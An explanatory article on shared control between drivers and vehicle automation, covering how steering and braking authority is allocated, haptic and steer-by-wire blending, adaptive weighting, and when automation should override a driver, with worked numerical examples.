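# Shared control between drivers and automation: who holds authority, and whether synthesised supervisory logic is easier to understand

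## What is shared control, and what is the authority-allocation problem?

In many cars, the driver and an automated system can both steer and brake. When they act on the same driving task at the same time, engineers call it shared control, and some rule has to determine whose command counts.

Suppose a driver on a motorway steers out to overtake a lorry, and her car's side sensors detect another vehicle in the lane she is moving into. The car could sound a chime and leave the steering to her. It could apply a torque (a turning force) to the steering wheel, which she would feel and could push against. If the car has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, it could hold the road wheels straight however she turns the steering wheel.

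The chime is an advisory, meaning a warning or suggestion that leaves the vehicle's motion to the driver. The other two responses are direct interventions, in which the automation itself changes the vehicle's motion. They differ in who can override whom, that is, whose command can replace the other's. The driver can override the automation by pushing hard enough against the torque, but when the car holds its wheels straight, the automation overrides the driver.

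Control authority is how far an agent's command determines what the vehicle does, and researchers often write it as a weight between 0 and 1. Authority allocation is the rule that sets each agent's control authority, and it may be fixed or change with the situation. In shared control, the driver and the automation both apply torque to the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, they take turns controlling the vehicle.

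### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary of shared control is older than automated cars and goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated undersea machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* that shared control there meant human and machine working on the same task at the same time. The machine might extend what the person can do, as power steering does, or relieve the person of part of the load. In traded control, they work on the same task at different times.

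Researchers have never used the term "shared control" entirely consistently. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) cites the same 1978 report but swaps its two definitions. This looks like a mistake, because in the rest of the review shared control mostly means the driver and automation acting together. Researchers also disagree about whether control is shared when the driver steers and the automation handles the pedals. Some think it is, but according to Marcano and colleagues, most think it isn't, because the two agents are doing different tasks.

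Marcano and colleagues use a stricter definition in their review, taken from Abbink and co-workers. The human and the machine must act continuously on the same specific task. Both must perceive and act, which excludes systems that only warn. Each must also be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances, which excludes anti-lock brakes, because no driver could release and reapply the brake on a single wheel many times a second. By this definition, the chime in the motorway example is not shared control. The choice between chime and torque is still a choice about authority, because a car that only chimes leaves all authority with the driver.

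### Familiar functions and the SAE levels

Most drivers have come across several of these arrangements. A lane-departure warning, which beeps or vibrates when the car drifts across a line, is an advisory. Automatic emergency braking is a direct intervention, because the car brakes by itself when a collision looks imminent. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver and the automation trade control of the speed: the driver hands it over by switching the function on and can take it back with the brake pedal. The driver steers throughout.

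Lane-keeping assistance is harder to classify because the name covers more than one design. Some systems nudge the steering only when the car nears the line, which is a brief direct intervention. Others apply a guiding torque all the time while the driver also steers, which is shared control even in the strict sense. Marcano and colleagues judged in 2020 that most advanced driver assistance still worked by trading control. They also judged that drivers tend to trust such systems too much and then fail to take over at short notice.

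Manufacturers and regulators usually describe a car's automation by its level on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The 2026 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines Level 0 as no driving automation. Level 1 supports the driver in steering or speed, and Level 2 in both, while the driver supervises continually. A Level 3 system drives by itself under defined conditions but needs a human to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within its defined conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive in all conditions in which humans can.

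The levels do not determine who has authority at a given moment. They describe sustained operation, so they exclude emergency braking, momentary lane-keeping assistance and warnings. A car that can brake when its driver has not may therefore still be Level 0. The levels also reflect what the manufacturer intended, not what the driver is actually doing. In the previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. The committee behind that edition deliberately avoided the phrase "the driver has control", partly because saying that the driver does not have control might wrongly suggest that the human had lost all authority. The 2021 text does specify what happens when the user asks to take back the driving. Systems at Levels 1 to 3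 disengage immediately, whereas a Level 4 or 5 system may delay, for example until it has steered the car out of a tightly spaced convoy. But this rule covers only the handover and gives no guidance for moments when the driver and the system are both turning the wheel. Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) also criticised the scheme itself, arguing in *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition* that the definition of Level 3 was incomplete and that at least one important level was missing.

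### How authority changes hands

Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, sort transfers of control between driver and automation into four types, according to who initiates the transfer and who is in control afterwards.

| Who initiates | Who controls afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | The driver notices that the automation has missed an obstacle and takes the wheel |
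| Driver | Automation | The driver switches on adaptive cruise control |
| Automation | Driver | The automation detects a crash ahead that it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over |
| Automation | Automation | The driver has a heart attack and the automation takes over |

Whoever starts a change of control is usually ready for it, but the other party may not be, which makes the third type the dangerous one. Lu and de Winter report one group's advice that drivers need at least seven seconds' warning to take over safely, and another group's finding that drivers need around 40 seconds to resume and steady their control of the car. The figures differ partly because the simulator conditions differed and partly because the groups defined a complete takeover differently. A driver can have hands on the wheel and eyes on the road well before the driving is stable.

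Changes that the driver starts also carry risks. *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) points out that users of Level 3 automation may choose to override it without a request from the system, which could make driving less safe. For the fourth type, Lu and de Winter recommend that the automation act without human consent only if the human would otherwise be hurt.

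Their definition of a transition excludes temporary interruptions, because it requires a move from one settled state of driving to another. So when the car resists the overtaking driver for a second and then lets go, no transition has occurred, although authority has plainly moved. The framework allows for such cases by putting adjustable weights on the human's and the automation's commands, but its four types do not classify them.

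### Two meanings of "supervisory control"

In the older sense of supervisory control, the supervisor is a person who sets goals for a computer to carry out, watches it, and steps in when necessary. Slides by Toshiyuki Inagaki, a researcher on human-machine systems, label Level 2 driving "human supervisory control" and list its known problems, including over-trust, fading skill and confusion about which mode the system is in. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman describes the same arrangement and identifies the difficulty as ensuring that the human supervisor can intervene effectively when needed.

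Control theory uses "supervisor" in a second sense, for software that watches the vehicle and decides which commands to allow, change or force. On the motorway, a software supervisor might let every steering command through until the side sensors detect a vehicle, and then block further steering towards it. Engineers can write such a supervisor by hand or compute it from a formal statement of what the vehicle must always or never do. This supervisor may check the human, whereas in the first sense the human checks the machine. From here on, "supervisor" means the software.

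### Gaps, times and states

Two of the most common measures a supervisor acts on describe the gap to the vehicle ahead. Time headway is that gap divided by the following vehicle's speed. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap is shrinking. Suppose the overtaking driver is doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the lorry, 45 metres ahead, is doing 25. Her time headway is 45/30 = 1.5 seconds. The closing speed is 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 45/5 = 9 seconds. If the lorry were doing only 15 metres per second, the headway would still be 1.5 seconds but the time to collision would be 3 seconds.

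Time to collision and headway measure different dangers. Time to collision assumes that both vehicles hold their speeds, so it has no finite value when the driver follows a lorry at the same speed, however close she is. A system that monitored only time to collision would miss tailgating. Headway can be used to detect tailgating, but it doesn't depend on the lorry's speed.

To turn such numbers into behaviour, designers often use a finite-state machine. This is a fixed list of states, exactly one of which holds at any moment, together with rules for moving between them. Consider a machine with three states, whose thresholds are invented for the example:

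- In Monitor, the driver's commands pass through unchanged. If the time to collision falls below 4 seconds, the machine moves to Warn.
- In Warn, a chime sounds and the driver keeps full authority. If the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, the machine moves to Brake; if it rises above 6, back to Monitor.
- In Brake, the automation applies the brakes. When the time to collision rises above 6 seconds, the machine returns to Monitor.

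The machine stays in Monitor behind the faster lorry, where the time to collision is 9 seconds, and moves to Warn behind the slower one, where it is 3 seconds. If the driver then brakes, and the closing speed is 6 metres per second when the gap is down to 30 metres, the time to collision is 5 seconds. The chime continues because the machine returns to Monitor only above 6 seconds. Had the time to collision fallen from 9 to 5 seconds without ever dropping below 4, the machine would have stayed in Monitor and the chime would not have sounded. The response to the same reading therefore depends on the current state, which is the machine's only memory. The separation between the two thresholds also prevents the chime from repeatedly switching on and off when the time to collision hovers around a single value.

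### Why allocating authority is hard

Marcano and colleagues draw a sensible starting principle for allocating authority from comparisons such as a rider with a horse, or a parent teaching a child to cycle. The car should follow the driver's intention whenever that does not lead to danger, and should help in proportion to the risk. To apply this principle, the car has to estimate the danger, the driver's state, and how reliable its own sensing and control are in that situation, and all of these estimates are uncertain.

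When a driver on the motorway steers towards a lane where the sensors indicate a vehicle, the automation could be facing any of three situations. If she has not seen the vehicle, resisting her steering may prevent a crash. If she has seen it but is swerving to avoid debris in her own lane that the sensors missed, the same resistance pushes her towards the debris. If the sensors have mistaken a barrier for a vehicle, the lane is empty and the resistance is a nuisance. The steering angle and the sensor reading may be identical in all three cases, so a rule that resists her in the first may also resist her in the other two.

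Lu and de Winter, following earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, hold that whichever agent starts a change of authority, the driver or the automation, should first establish what the other can do at that moment. The driver needs to know the automation's limits on the current road and in the current weather, while the automation has to infer the driver's attention and intention from hands, eyes and pedals. Wang and colleagues list, as one of the field's fundamental open questions, how to allocate authority according to the two agents' abilities.

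A crash in Jiangxi Province, China, in October 2025 involved all of these uncertainties. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that a Changan saloon, travelling on an expressway with its driving assistance engaged, hit the back of a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane, killing a family of three. The car had failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation named over-reliance on the assistance and distracted driving as the primary causes. Many drivers now have similar assistance. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* cites Chinese ministry figures that put the penetration of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles at 70.5 per cent.

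In principle, a car can measure how long a driver's hands have been off the wheel, and under a different rule it might have used those 13 seconds to sound an alarm or slow down. The trailer is a harder problem. An allocation rule can respond to a hazard that the sensors report, or to a sensor that reports its own failure, but the software treats an undetected stationary trailer as empty road.

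## How can steering authority be divided from moment to moment?

A car can combine the driver's steering with the automation's either at the steering wheel or in a computer between the steering wheel and the road wheels. In most cars, a column joins the steering wheel to the road wheels, and an electric motor can turn the steering wheel at the same time as the driver does. Engineers call this haptic shared control because the driver feels the automation through her hands. A car with steer-by-wire has no such mechanical link, so it can use indirect shared control. A computer combines the angle of the steering wheel with an angle calculated by the automation and sends the result to the road wheels.

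As in the motorway example, the mechanism largely determines who can override whom. Marcano and colleagues assign final authority to the driver in haptic shared control and to the automation in indirect shared control.

### Sharing one steering wheel

An ordinary steering wheel carries information mainly from the driver to the car. Steele and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, proposed using it in both directions, so that drivers could steer and feel what the automation was doing through the same device. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, compare the result to a co-pilot with a hand on the wheel. Their software picks a point on the centre line of the road 10 metres ahead and calculates the steering-wheel angle that would take the car there. A motor then pulls the steering wheel towards that angle as a spring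 would:

T_automation = k × (θ_target − θ)

Here θ is the actual angle of the steering wheel, θ_target is the angle the software has calculated, and k is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. Griffiths and Gillespie set k to 1.2 newton metres per radian. If the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the target, the motor pulls back with about 0.2 newton metres, and at 20 degrees it pulls twice as hard.

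The stiffness determines how much authority the automation has. Suppose the driver pushes steadily with 0.5 newton metres to get round a pothole. If we ignore the tyres' tendency to straighten the steering, the wheel comes to rest where her torque balances the motor's, T_driver/k away from the target. With a stiffness k of 1.2, she moves it 24 degrees. If the designer doubles the stiffness, the same push moves it only 12 degrees.

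Griffiths and Gillespie describe the trade-off this creates. With a weak spring, a gust of wind or a sloping road surface pushes the car off its line when the driver is not correcting it. With a very stiff one, the driver struggles to steer anywhere else. They dealt with the second danger by capping the motor's torque at 0.82 newton metres, which it reaches when the wheel is 39 degrees from the target. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a force of about 4.3 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a tin of beans. Almost any driver can overcome it. (Production cars also have to respect legal limits on steering assistance, which the next section covers.)

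Many later designs do more than pull the wheel towards a target angle. Marcano and colleagues describe a scheme by van Paassen and co-workers that builds the torque from three parts. The first responds to the road ahead, so the wheel starts to turn before a bend even if the car is on course. The second corrects the car's position and grows as the car strays from its path. The third is the stiffness around the target angle, which the driver feels only when she turns the wheel away from it. Because the stiffness is separate, a designer can raise or lower the automation's authority while leaving the guidance more or less unchanged.

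The designer must also choose the path the automation follows. Drivers usually cut bends, so automation that tracks the lane centre will pull against a driver who is steering well. Marcano and colleagues cite one system that combined a humanlike path with all three parts of the torque and significantly reduced conflict between driver and automation.

### What guidance does to the driver

Griffiths and Gillespie tested their spring on 11 people in a fixed simulator. They followed a yellow line along a winding road at 15 miles per hour (24 km/h) and steered around orange obstacles on it. The automation could follow the line but had no information about the obstacles, and the participants knew that avoiding them was entirely their job. Each participant drove with and without guidance in three conditions: with a normal view, with a blank screen that showed the road for one second at the press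 of a key, and while identifying which of three loudspeakers had played a tone.

| Condition | Path error with guidance | Obstacles hit, without and with guidance | Other effect of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal view | 30% lower | 0.57% and 2.8% | – |
| One-second glimpses | 41% lower | 1.8% and 6.4% | 29% fewer glimpses |
| Locating tones | 38% lower | 3.4% and 4.3% (difference not significant) | Responses 18 milliseconds faster |

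The drivers kept to the line better and needed to look at the road less often, but they hit more obstacles. Each driver met 30 obstacles per drive, or 330 across the group, so the percentages imply that collisions rose from roughly two to nine with a normal view, and from roughly six to 21 when drivers could only glimpse the road.

The test was harsh because the automation steered straight at the obstacles and would have driven through every one if nobody had touched the wheel. But other conditions made it easier, since the torque was weak, the speed was low and the drivers had been told what the automation could not do. A driver who expects her car to detect everything, as many do, would probably fare worse. The experiment resembles the Jiangxi crash with the undetected trailer, except that these drivers had their hands on the wheel and avoided most of the obstacles.

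A driver who gets used to guidance may also steer badly when it stops. In another simulator experiment, 32 people drove the same 12-kilometre road five times at a fixed 100 km/h, with no other traffic. One drive had no guidance. Two had bandwidth guidance, which came on only when the software predicted that the car would be more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. One version switched off when the predicted error fell back to half a metre, and the other when it fell to 10 centimetres. The remaining two drives had continuous guidance, one at normal strength and one at double strength. Towards the end of each drive, just before a bend, the experimenters switched the guidance off without warning. They compared the drivers' steering on that bend with their steering on an identical bend earlier.

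| Guidance | Largest distance from lane centre, earlier bend | Largest distance, after the switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Beyond 0.5 m only | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Beyond 0.5 m, then back to 0.1 m | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

On average, drivers steered most accurately with the strongest guidance while it worked, but least accurately after it stopped. This loss of accuracy was brief because drivers adapted within the bend.

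How the drivers had been holding the wheel partly explains this. Under double-strength guidance, some resisted the motor while others almost let go. Letting go made some sense, since the guidance alone would have kept the car an average of 0.16 metres from the centre, compared with 0.23 metres for people driving without help. Drivers who had been resisting the continuous guidance tended to drift towards the inside of the bend when it disappeared, because the force they had been pushing against was gone.

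The experimenters thought the after-effects were less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. Their evidence was that drivers who lost double-strength guidance came no closer than 3.7 seconds to crossing a lane line, on average, whereas people steering by themselves had come within about 2.4 seconds at some point in the main part of the drive. But the first figure is the closest approach in 389 metres and the second is the closest in more than ten kilometres, and a longer drive gives more chances for a close approach. On the same bend, drivers without any guidance stayed 5.2 seconds away. The after-effects therefore look more serious than the experimenters suggested, at least for the stronger setting.

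Bandwidth guidance avoided most of this trouble. It prevented large errors about as well as continuous guidance did, and most drivers never noticed that it had stopped, because they had rarely strayed far enough to trigger it. But they steered less precisely with it, and some found the simpler version annoying because it kept switching on and off. It seems safer than continuous guidance for a car whose guidance may fail without warning.

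### Mixing two commands

Steer-by-wire removes the tug-of-war at the steering wheel. The computer takes the driver's steering angle and the automation's and calculates a weighted average:

δ = (1 − α) · δ_driver + α · δ_automation

The result δ is the angle the road wheels take, and α is the automation's share of the authority, between 0 and 1. The driver steers alone when α is 0, and her steering has no effect when α is 1.

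Suppose the driver commands 4 degrees to the left (+4) and the automation commands 2 degrees to the right (−2). With α at 0.3, the wheels turn 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−2) = +2.2 degrees, so the car goes left, but less sharply than the driver commanded. With α at 0.7, they turn 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.2 degrees, so the car drifts slightly to the right even though the driver is steering left.

In a haptic system, the driver feels a disagreement with the automation in her hands straight away, but in a steer-by-wire system she may learn of it only from the way the car moves. Marcano and colleagues therefore hold that a steer-by-wire system must always apply some artificial force to the steering wheel, so that the driver can tell what the automation is doing.

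Worse, averaging can combine two safe steering commands into an unsafe one. For example, a broken-down car may block the lane with room to pass on either side. If the driver steers 4 degrees left and the automation 4 degrees right, equal weights give 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0, and the car drives straight into the obstacle.

Unequal weights may not help. In this example the mixed angle is 4 − 8α. If the car must steer at least 3 degrees to either side to clear the obstacle, it does so only when α is at most 0.125 or at least 0.875. Between those values, two safe commands combine to cause a collision. The safe angles lie on both sides of a gap, and the average of one angle from each side can easily fall inside it. Averaging is reasonable when the driver and the automation are attempting slightly different versions of the same manoeuvre. If they are attempting different manoeuvres, the computer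 has to pick one or check that the mixed command is safe before using it, as the blending methods with formal guarantees in a later section do.

Opposite swerves can cancel out on a shared steering wheel too, but only until the driver pushes harder than the motor's cap.

### Following the driver's intention

In *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2017) examined how fixed weights affect the driver. They simulated a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), using a mathematical model of a driver who looks one second ahead and chooses the steering that best balances accuracy against effort. They assumed that the modelled driver had learned the mixing rule and took it into account, much as people learn the feel of an unfamiliar car.

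When the driver and the automation were following the same path, giving the automation a larger share of steering authority improved tracking and reduced the driver's effort. In a second scenario, where the driver wanted to avoid an obstacle that the automation had not detected, a larger share for the automation meant more effort and a poorer swerve, because the automation kept steering the car back to its original path. A model driver that had not learned the mixing rule did even worse because it didn't turn the wheel further to compensate.

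No fixed weight suits both situations, so Li and colleagues let the weights change. At every moment, their software calculates how the driver would steer if she agreed with the automation and compares this with how she is steering. It averages the difference over the past second, so small differences in opposite directions tend to cancel out. If the average reaches 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees of steering wheel angle), the software treats this as a sign that she intends to go somewhere else and raises the weight given to her steering from 0.3 to 0.7. In the simulation, this allowed the car both to follow the path closely and to avoid the obstacle.

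Detecting the change of intention took a second, however, during which the car travelled 20 metres. A lower threshold would speed up detection but cause more false alarms. The driver's steering input also dropped suddenly right after the switch, because a driver with more weight needs less input for the same effect. If the automation is steering straight ahead and the driver needs 3 degrees at the road wheels, she has to ask for 10 degrees when her weight is 0.3, but just over 4 when it is 0.7. The model driver had access to the new weight and reduced its steering at once. A person still asking for 10 degrees would get 7, more than twice what she needed, in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Li and colleagues acknowledge the drop as a drawback and call for a smoother change of weights.

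Li and colleagues also describe the simulations as validating their driver model, because it behaved as one would intuitively expect. This is weak support, since no human drove the system. They say it remains to be tested how well people can learn such a mixing rule in practice, and the results on effort depend on this.

Another limitation of the detection rule is that it treats any lasting disagreement as a deliberate choice. A driver who drifts out of her lane while reading a message also steers differently from the automation, so the rule would give her more authority.

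### Responding to risk, and to whoever is causing it

For this reason, many designs adapt authority to something other than intention. *A review of shared control in automated vehicles*, a follow-up by the group behind the Marcano review, covers 20 studies published from 2017 to August 2022, each testing a shared-control system on at least five drivers. The most common basis for adaptation, at 48 per cent, was the driver's condition or behaviour, including distraction, drowsiness, hand position and grip. Safety measures such as time to collision came next at 28 per cent. The rest was split equally between signs of conflict at the steering wheel, such as opposing torques, and driving performance, such as distance from the lane centre.

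A rule could set the automation's share of authority, α, according to the time to collision. With invented thresholds, α is 0 above 4 seconds and rises linearly to 1 at 1.5 seconds. If the driver asks for +4 degrees and the automation asks for −2, the road wheels turn +1.6 degrees at 3 seconds, when α is 0.4, and −0.8 degrees at 2 seconds, when α is 0.8. Within about a second, the car goes from steering less sharply than she asks to steering in the opposite direction.

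In haptic systems, a similar shift can happen without a separate rule. If the automation's torque grows with the car's distance from its intended path, the automation gains authority as the car approaches the edge of the lane.

All of these rules give the automation more authority as danger increases, which makes sense if the driver is causing the danger. In *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021) assume instead that the automation is the source of danger, because it may be working badly without having failed completely. Their system therefore gives the automation less authority as danger increases.

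The software first predicts where the car will be in half a second if it follows the automation's current, possibly faulty, commands. It then scores the sideways risk and the forward-and-back risk from 0 to 1. The sideways risk depends on how near the car will be to the edge of the safe area, and the forward-and-back risk depends on the distances and speed differences to the surrounding vehicles. Fuzzy rules turn the two scores into an upper limit on the automation's authority. The limit is close to 1 when both risks are low. The rules use words rather than exact thresholds (for example, "if the risk is big, the authority is low"), and the limit changes gradually because the categories overlap.

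If a faulty command is too large or points the wrong way, the system replaces it with a fraction of the automation's original command. Suppose the original command is to steer 5 degrees, a fault changes it to 22, and the fraction is 0.4. The automation then contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 degrees, and the driver must supply the other 3.

Huang and colleagues tested this with two simulated faults. In one, a steering error grew to 0.3 radians (17 degrees) over one second, and the car still kept its lane. In the other, the car accelerated by an extra 3 metres per second squared on a bend, and its speed wavered only slightly.

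The driver who made up the difference was again a mathematical model. Huang and colleagues used five people's lane changes in a simulator only to fit the model's parameters. The model responded to the fault with a lag of 0.2 seconds. A person who is already steering attentively might respond about that quickly, but by Lu and de Winter's figures, someone taking over from automation needs many times longer. The simulations show that the method works if the driver is ready, but it is harder to establish whether she will be.

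The method also relies on knowing what the automation would have done without the fault. This is possible when, for example, the fault is in a steering motor and the original command is still available for comparison. But Huang and colleagues also mention sun glare and rain as causes of degraded automation, and these could corrupt the original command itself. If the sensors miss a stationary trailer, a risk score based on their data stays low, and the automation keeps nearly all of its authority.

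A system that shifts authority between the driver and the automation needs independent evidence of which one has made the mistake, such as a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or a second sensor whose readings conflict with the first. A short time to collision doesn't provide that evidence, so designers who adapt authority to risk alone are assuming in advance which one to trust.

### Tests with people and in real cars

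*Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) tested mixing with human drivers during takeovers, when authority has to change fastest. In a simulator, 32 drivers sat in a vehicle while the automation followed another vehicle. The automation then prompted them to take over, and the vehicle ahead braked very hard, either one second later or, in the urgent version, at the same moment. On some drives, the participants received full control immediately. On others, the computer mixed their steering and pedal inputs equally with inputs recorded from an experienced driver.

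On average, sharing control kept drivers further from a collision. In the urgent version, the shortest time to collision improved by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 of the 32 drivers, stayed about the same for five and got worse for one. But several drivers crashed in the urgent version while sharing control. Drivers also generally took longer to brake, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to reliance on the system's help. The fixed weight may have contributed to the crashes, because with equal shares a driver who brakes fully gets only half of that braking unless the automation also brakes.

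Zhou and colleagues link the worse outcomes to a higher mental workload and suggest that training could help. Their evidence for the link is weak because the group that did worse had only one person. The crashes matter more to designers, because an average improvement is little reassurance if the same strategy causes some drivers to crash in the most urgent cases. The experiment was too small to show how often that would happen.

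Very little of this research has used real cars. Of the 20 studies in *A review of shared control in automated vehicles*, 11 used stationary simulators, eight used moving simulators, and one, published in 2022, used a real vehicle. The studies averaged 15 participants, and the oldest participant whose age was reported was 62. Only one study compared shared control with traded control, which is more common in driver assistance.

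Stationary simulators are a particular problem for haptic guidance because drivers judge steering wheel forces together with the car's motion. Simulators also tend to give the automation perfect information. The review found no study that adapted authority to the automation's own condition, such as uncertainty in its sensing, and suggests this is probably because automation in a simulator works under ideal conditions.

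## Who should have the final say when driver and automation disagree?

When the driver's and the automation's steering angles differ slightly, the car can divide authority between them. But if one starts to change lane while the other keeps to the current lane, one of them has to be able to overrule the other. Many researchers think the driver must always have the final say. Others would let the automation overrule a driver who is making a dangerous mistake or cannot react in time. Still others would make authority depend on what the driver and the automation can each do at that moment.

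### Always the driver

The argument for human authority comes largely from aviation. In his NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) described accidents in which the automation had worked exactly as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. He wanted automation to be a tool for pilots, and called this approach human-centred. According to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), one reason to rely on human judgement is that neither the technology nor its designer can foresee everything that may happen in a complex environment. For example, a driver may have to swerve around debris that the car's sensors have missed.

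Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, apply the principle to cars. Their first design guideline is that the human always remains in control, although authority may shift smoothly. They argue that haptic guidance meets this guideline as long as the motor's force stays below the maximum a person can produce.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because drivers differ in strength and a force that a driver can eventually overcome may still delay her in an emergency. Abbink and colleagues also found that none of the user studies of guidance with fixed authority explained how the experimenters chose their forces. Most seemed to have used trial and error.

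### When the driver cannot respond

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. They consider a distracted driver who does nothing when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up from behind. If the automation may never act without the driver's consent, it can detect either mistake and still have to let the crash happen.

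They compare warning with acting by multiplying probabilities. If the driver has failed to brake, automatic braking prevents the crash when the computer detects both the danger and her failure to respond. With invented probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98, that happens 0.95 × 0.98 = 93 per cent of the time. A warning works only if the driver also heeds it, so if she does so 80 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 74 per cent. In this model, automatic braking therefore prevents at least as many crashes as a warning, provided that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them.

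False alarms are equally frequent whether the system warns the driver or brakes, because the same faulty judgement triggers both responses. An unnecessary chime is annoying, but unnecessary braking may cause the vehicle behind to hit the car.

For the lane change, Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, which temporarily blocks the driver's steering, from soft protection, which only resists it, like the torque in the motorway example. Hard protection prevents the most crashes in their model, but it also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because it stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

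Inagaki and co-workers had tested both situations in a driving simulator. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented crashes better than a warning did. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so false alarms cannot explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. Soft protection would be a compromise.

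### Authority that follows ability

*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. A common rule connecting these ideas is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. For example, a sleeping driver should not have sole authority over the steering, and a driver should not have to answer for where the car goes if it does not respond to her steering.

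This approach also separates the authority to steer from the authority to decide who steers, which is the final say. An automated system might do all the steering while the driver keeps the right to take back control at any moment.

HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, shows how hard it is to follow the ranking consistently. Its automation could take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. The driver could still take back control, even though the automation had intervened because she was unable to cope. The designers accepted this inconsistency because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override an intervention.

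The ranking also relies on the car's uncertain estimates of both parties' abilities, which can change within a second.

### Comparing the expected harm

Inagaki and Sheridan's model contains probabilities but no measure of how harmful each outcome is. Adding one makes it possible to calculate when an override does less harm on average than leaving the driver alone. All the numbers that follow are invented.

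Suppose the automation estimates a probability of 0.6 that a hazard is real, and a probability of 0.2 that the driver has missed it. A crash costs 100 units of harm and a needless override costs 5. If the automation defers to the driver, a crash happens only when the hazard is real and she has missed it:

expected harm of deferring = 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12

If it intervenes, we can assume for now that it always prevents the crash. The harm then comes from the cases where there was no hazard:

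expected harm of intervening = 0.4 × 5 = 2

Intervening is clearly better on these numbers. It remains better if we also count an override as needless whenever the driver has already seen a real hazard. That adds 0.6 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.4 and brings the total to 4.4.

Returning to the simpler version, the table gives the point at which each estimate would reverse the result if the others stayed the same.

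| Estimate | Value in the example | Deferring is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the hazard is real | 0.6 | below 0.2 |
| Probability that the driver has missed it | 0.2 | below about 0.033 |
| Harm of a crash | 100 | below about 17 |
| Harm of a needless override | 5 | above 30 |

The probability that the hazard is real has to change by a factor of only three, whereas each of the others has to change by a factor of six. It matters more because it affects both sides of the comparison. A lower probability makes deferring safer and an override more likely to be needless.

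Engineers can study the harm done by crashes and needless braking before they sell the car, but the software has to re-estimate the probability of a hazard at every moment. A faulty sensor can distort that estimate without anyone noticing. If the true probability is 0.05, the expected harm is 1 for deferring to the driver and 4.75 for intervening. But a system still using an estimate of 0.6 will calculate 12 for deferring and 2 for intervening, and override the driver.

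A warning from even an accurate sensor may not justify much confidence, because real hazards are rare. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, and the sensor detects 99 per cent of hazards but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe situations. In 100,000 situations, it will detect 99 of the 100 hazards and raise 999 false alarms. Only 9 per cent of its warnings are true, well below the 20 per cent at which intervening becomes worthwhile. Reaching 20 per cent would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.4 per cent.

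The harm of a needless override also depends on the kind of override. A value of 5 may be reasonable for a brief touch of the brakes, but if the car stops the driver from steering around debris, the harm might be 50. The expected harm of intervening is then 0.4 × 50 = 20, compared with 12 for deferring, so deferring is better.

Soft protection can do better than either when the harm is moderate. Suppose a needless hard block does 20 units of harm, so that the expected harm of hard protection is 8. Needless soft protection does only 1 unit of harm because the driver can push through, but she also pushes through 30 per cent of the time when she is wrong. The expected harm of soft protection is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 3.6 from crashes plus 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from needless resistance, or 4 in total. Designers therefore need to measure how often a mistaken driver pushes through.

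### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft makers have used both hard and soft limits for decades. Billings described aircraft with envelope protection, which keeps pilots within a set range of flight conditions. Airbus generally makes the limits hard. In normal operation, an A320 pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees however far she pushes the sidestick. Boeing made the 777's limits soft. The controls become heavier beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank further.

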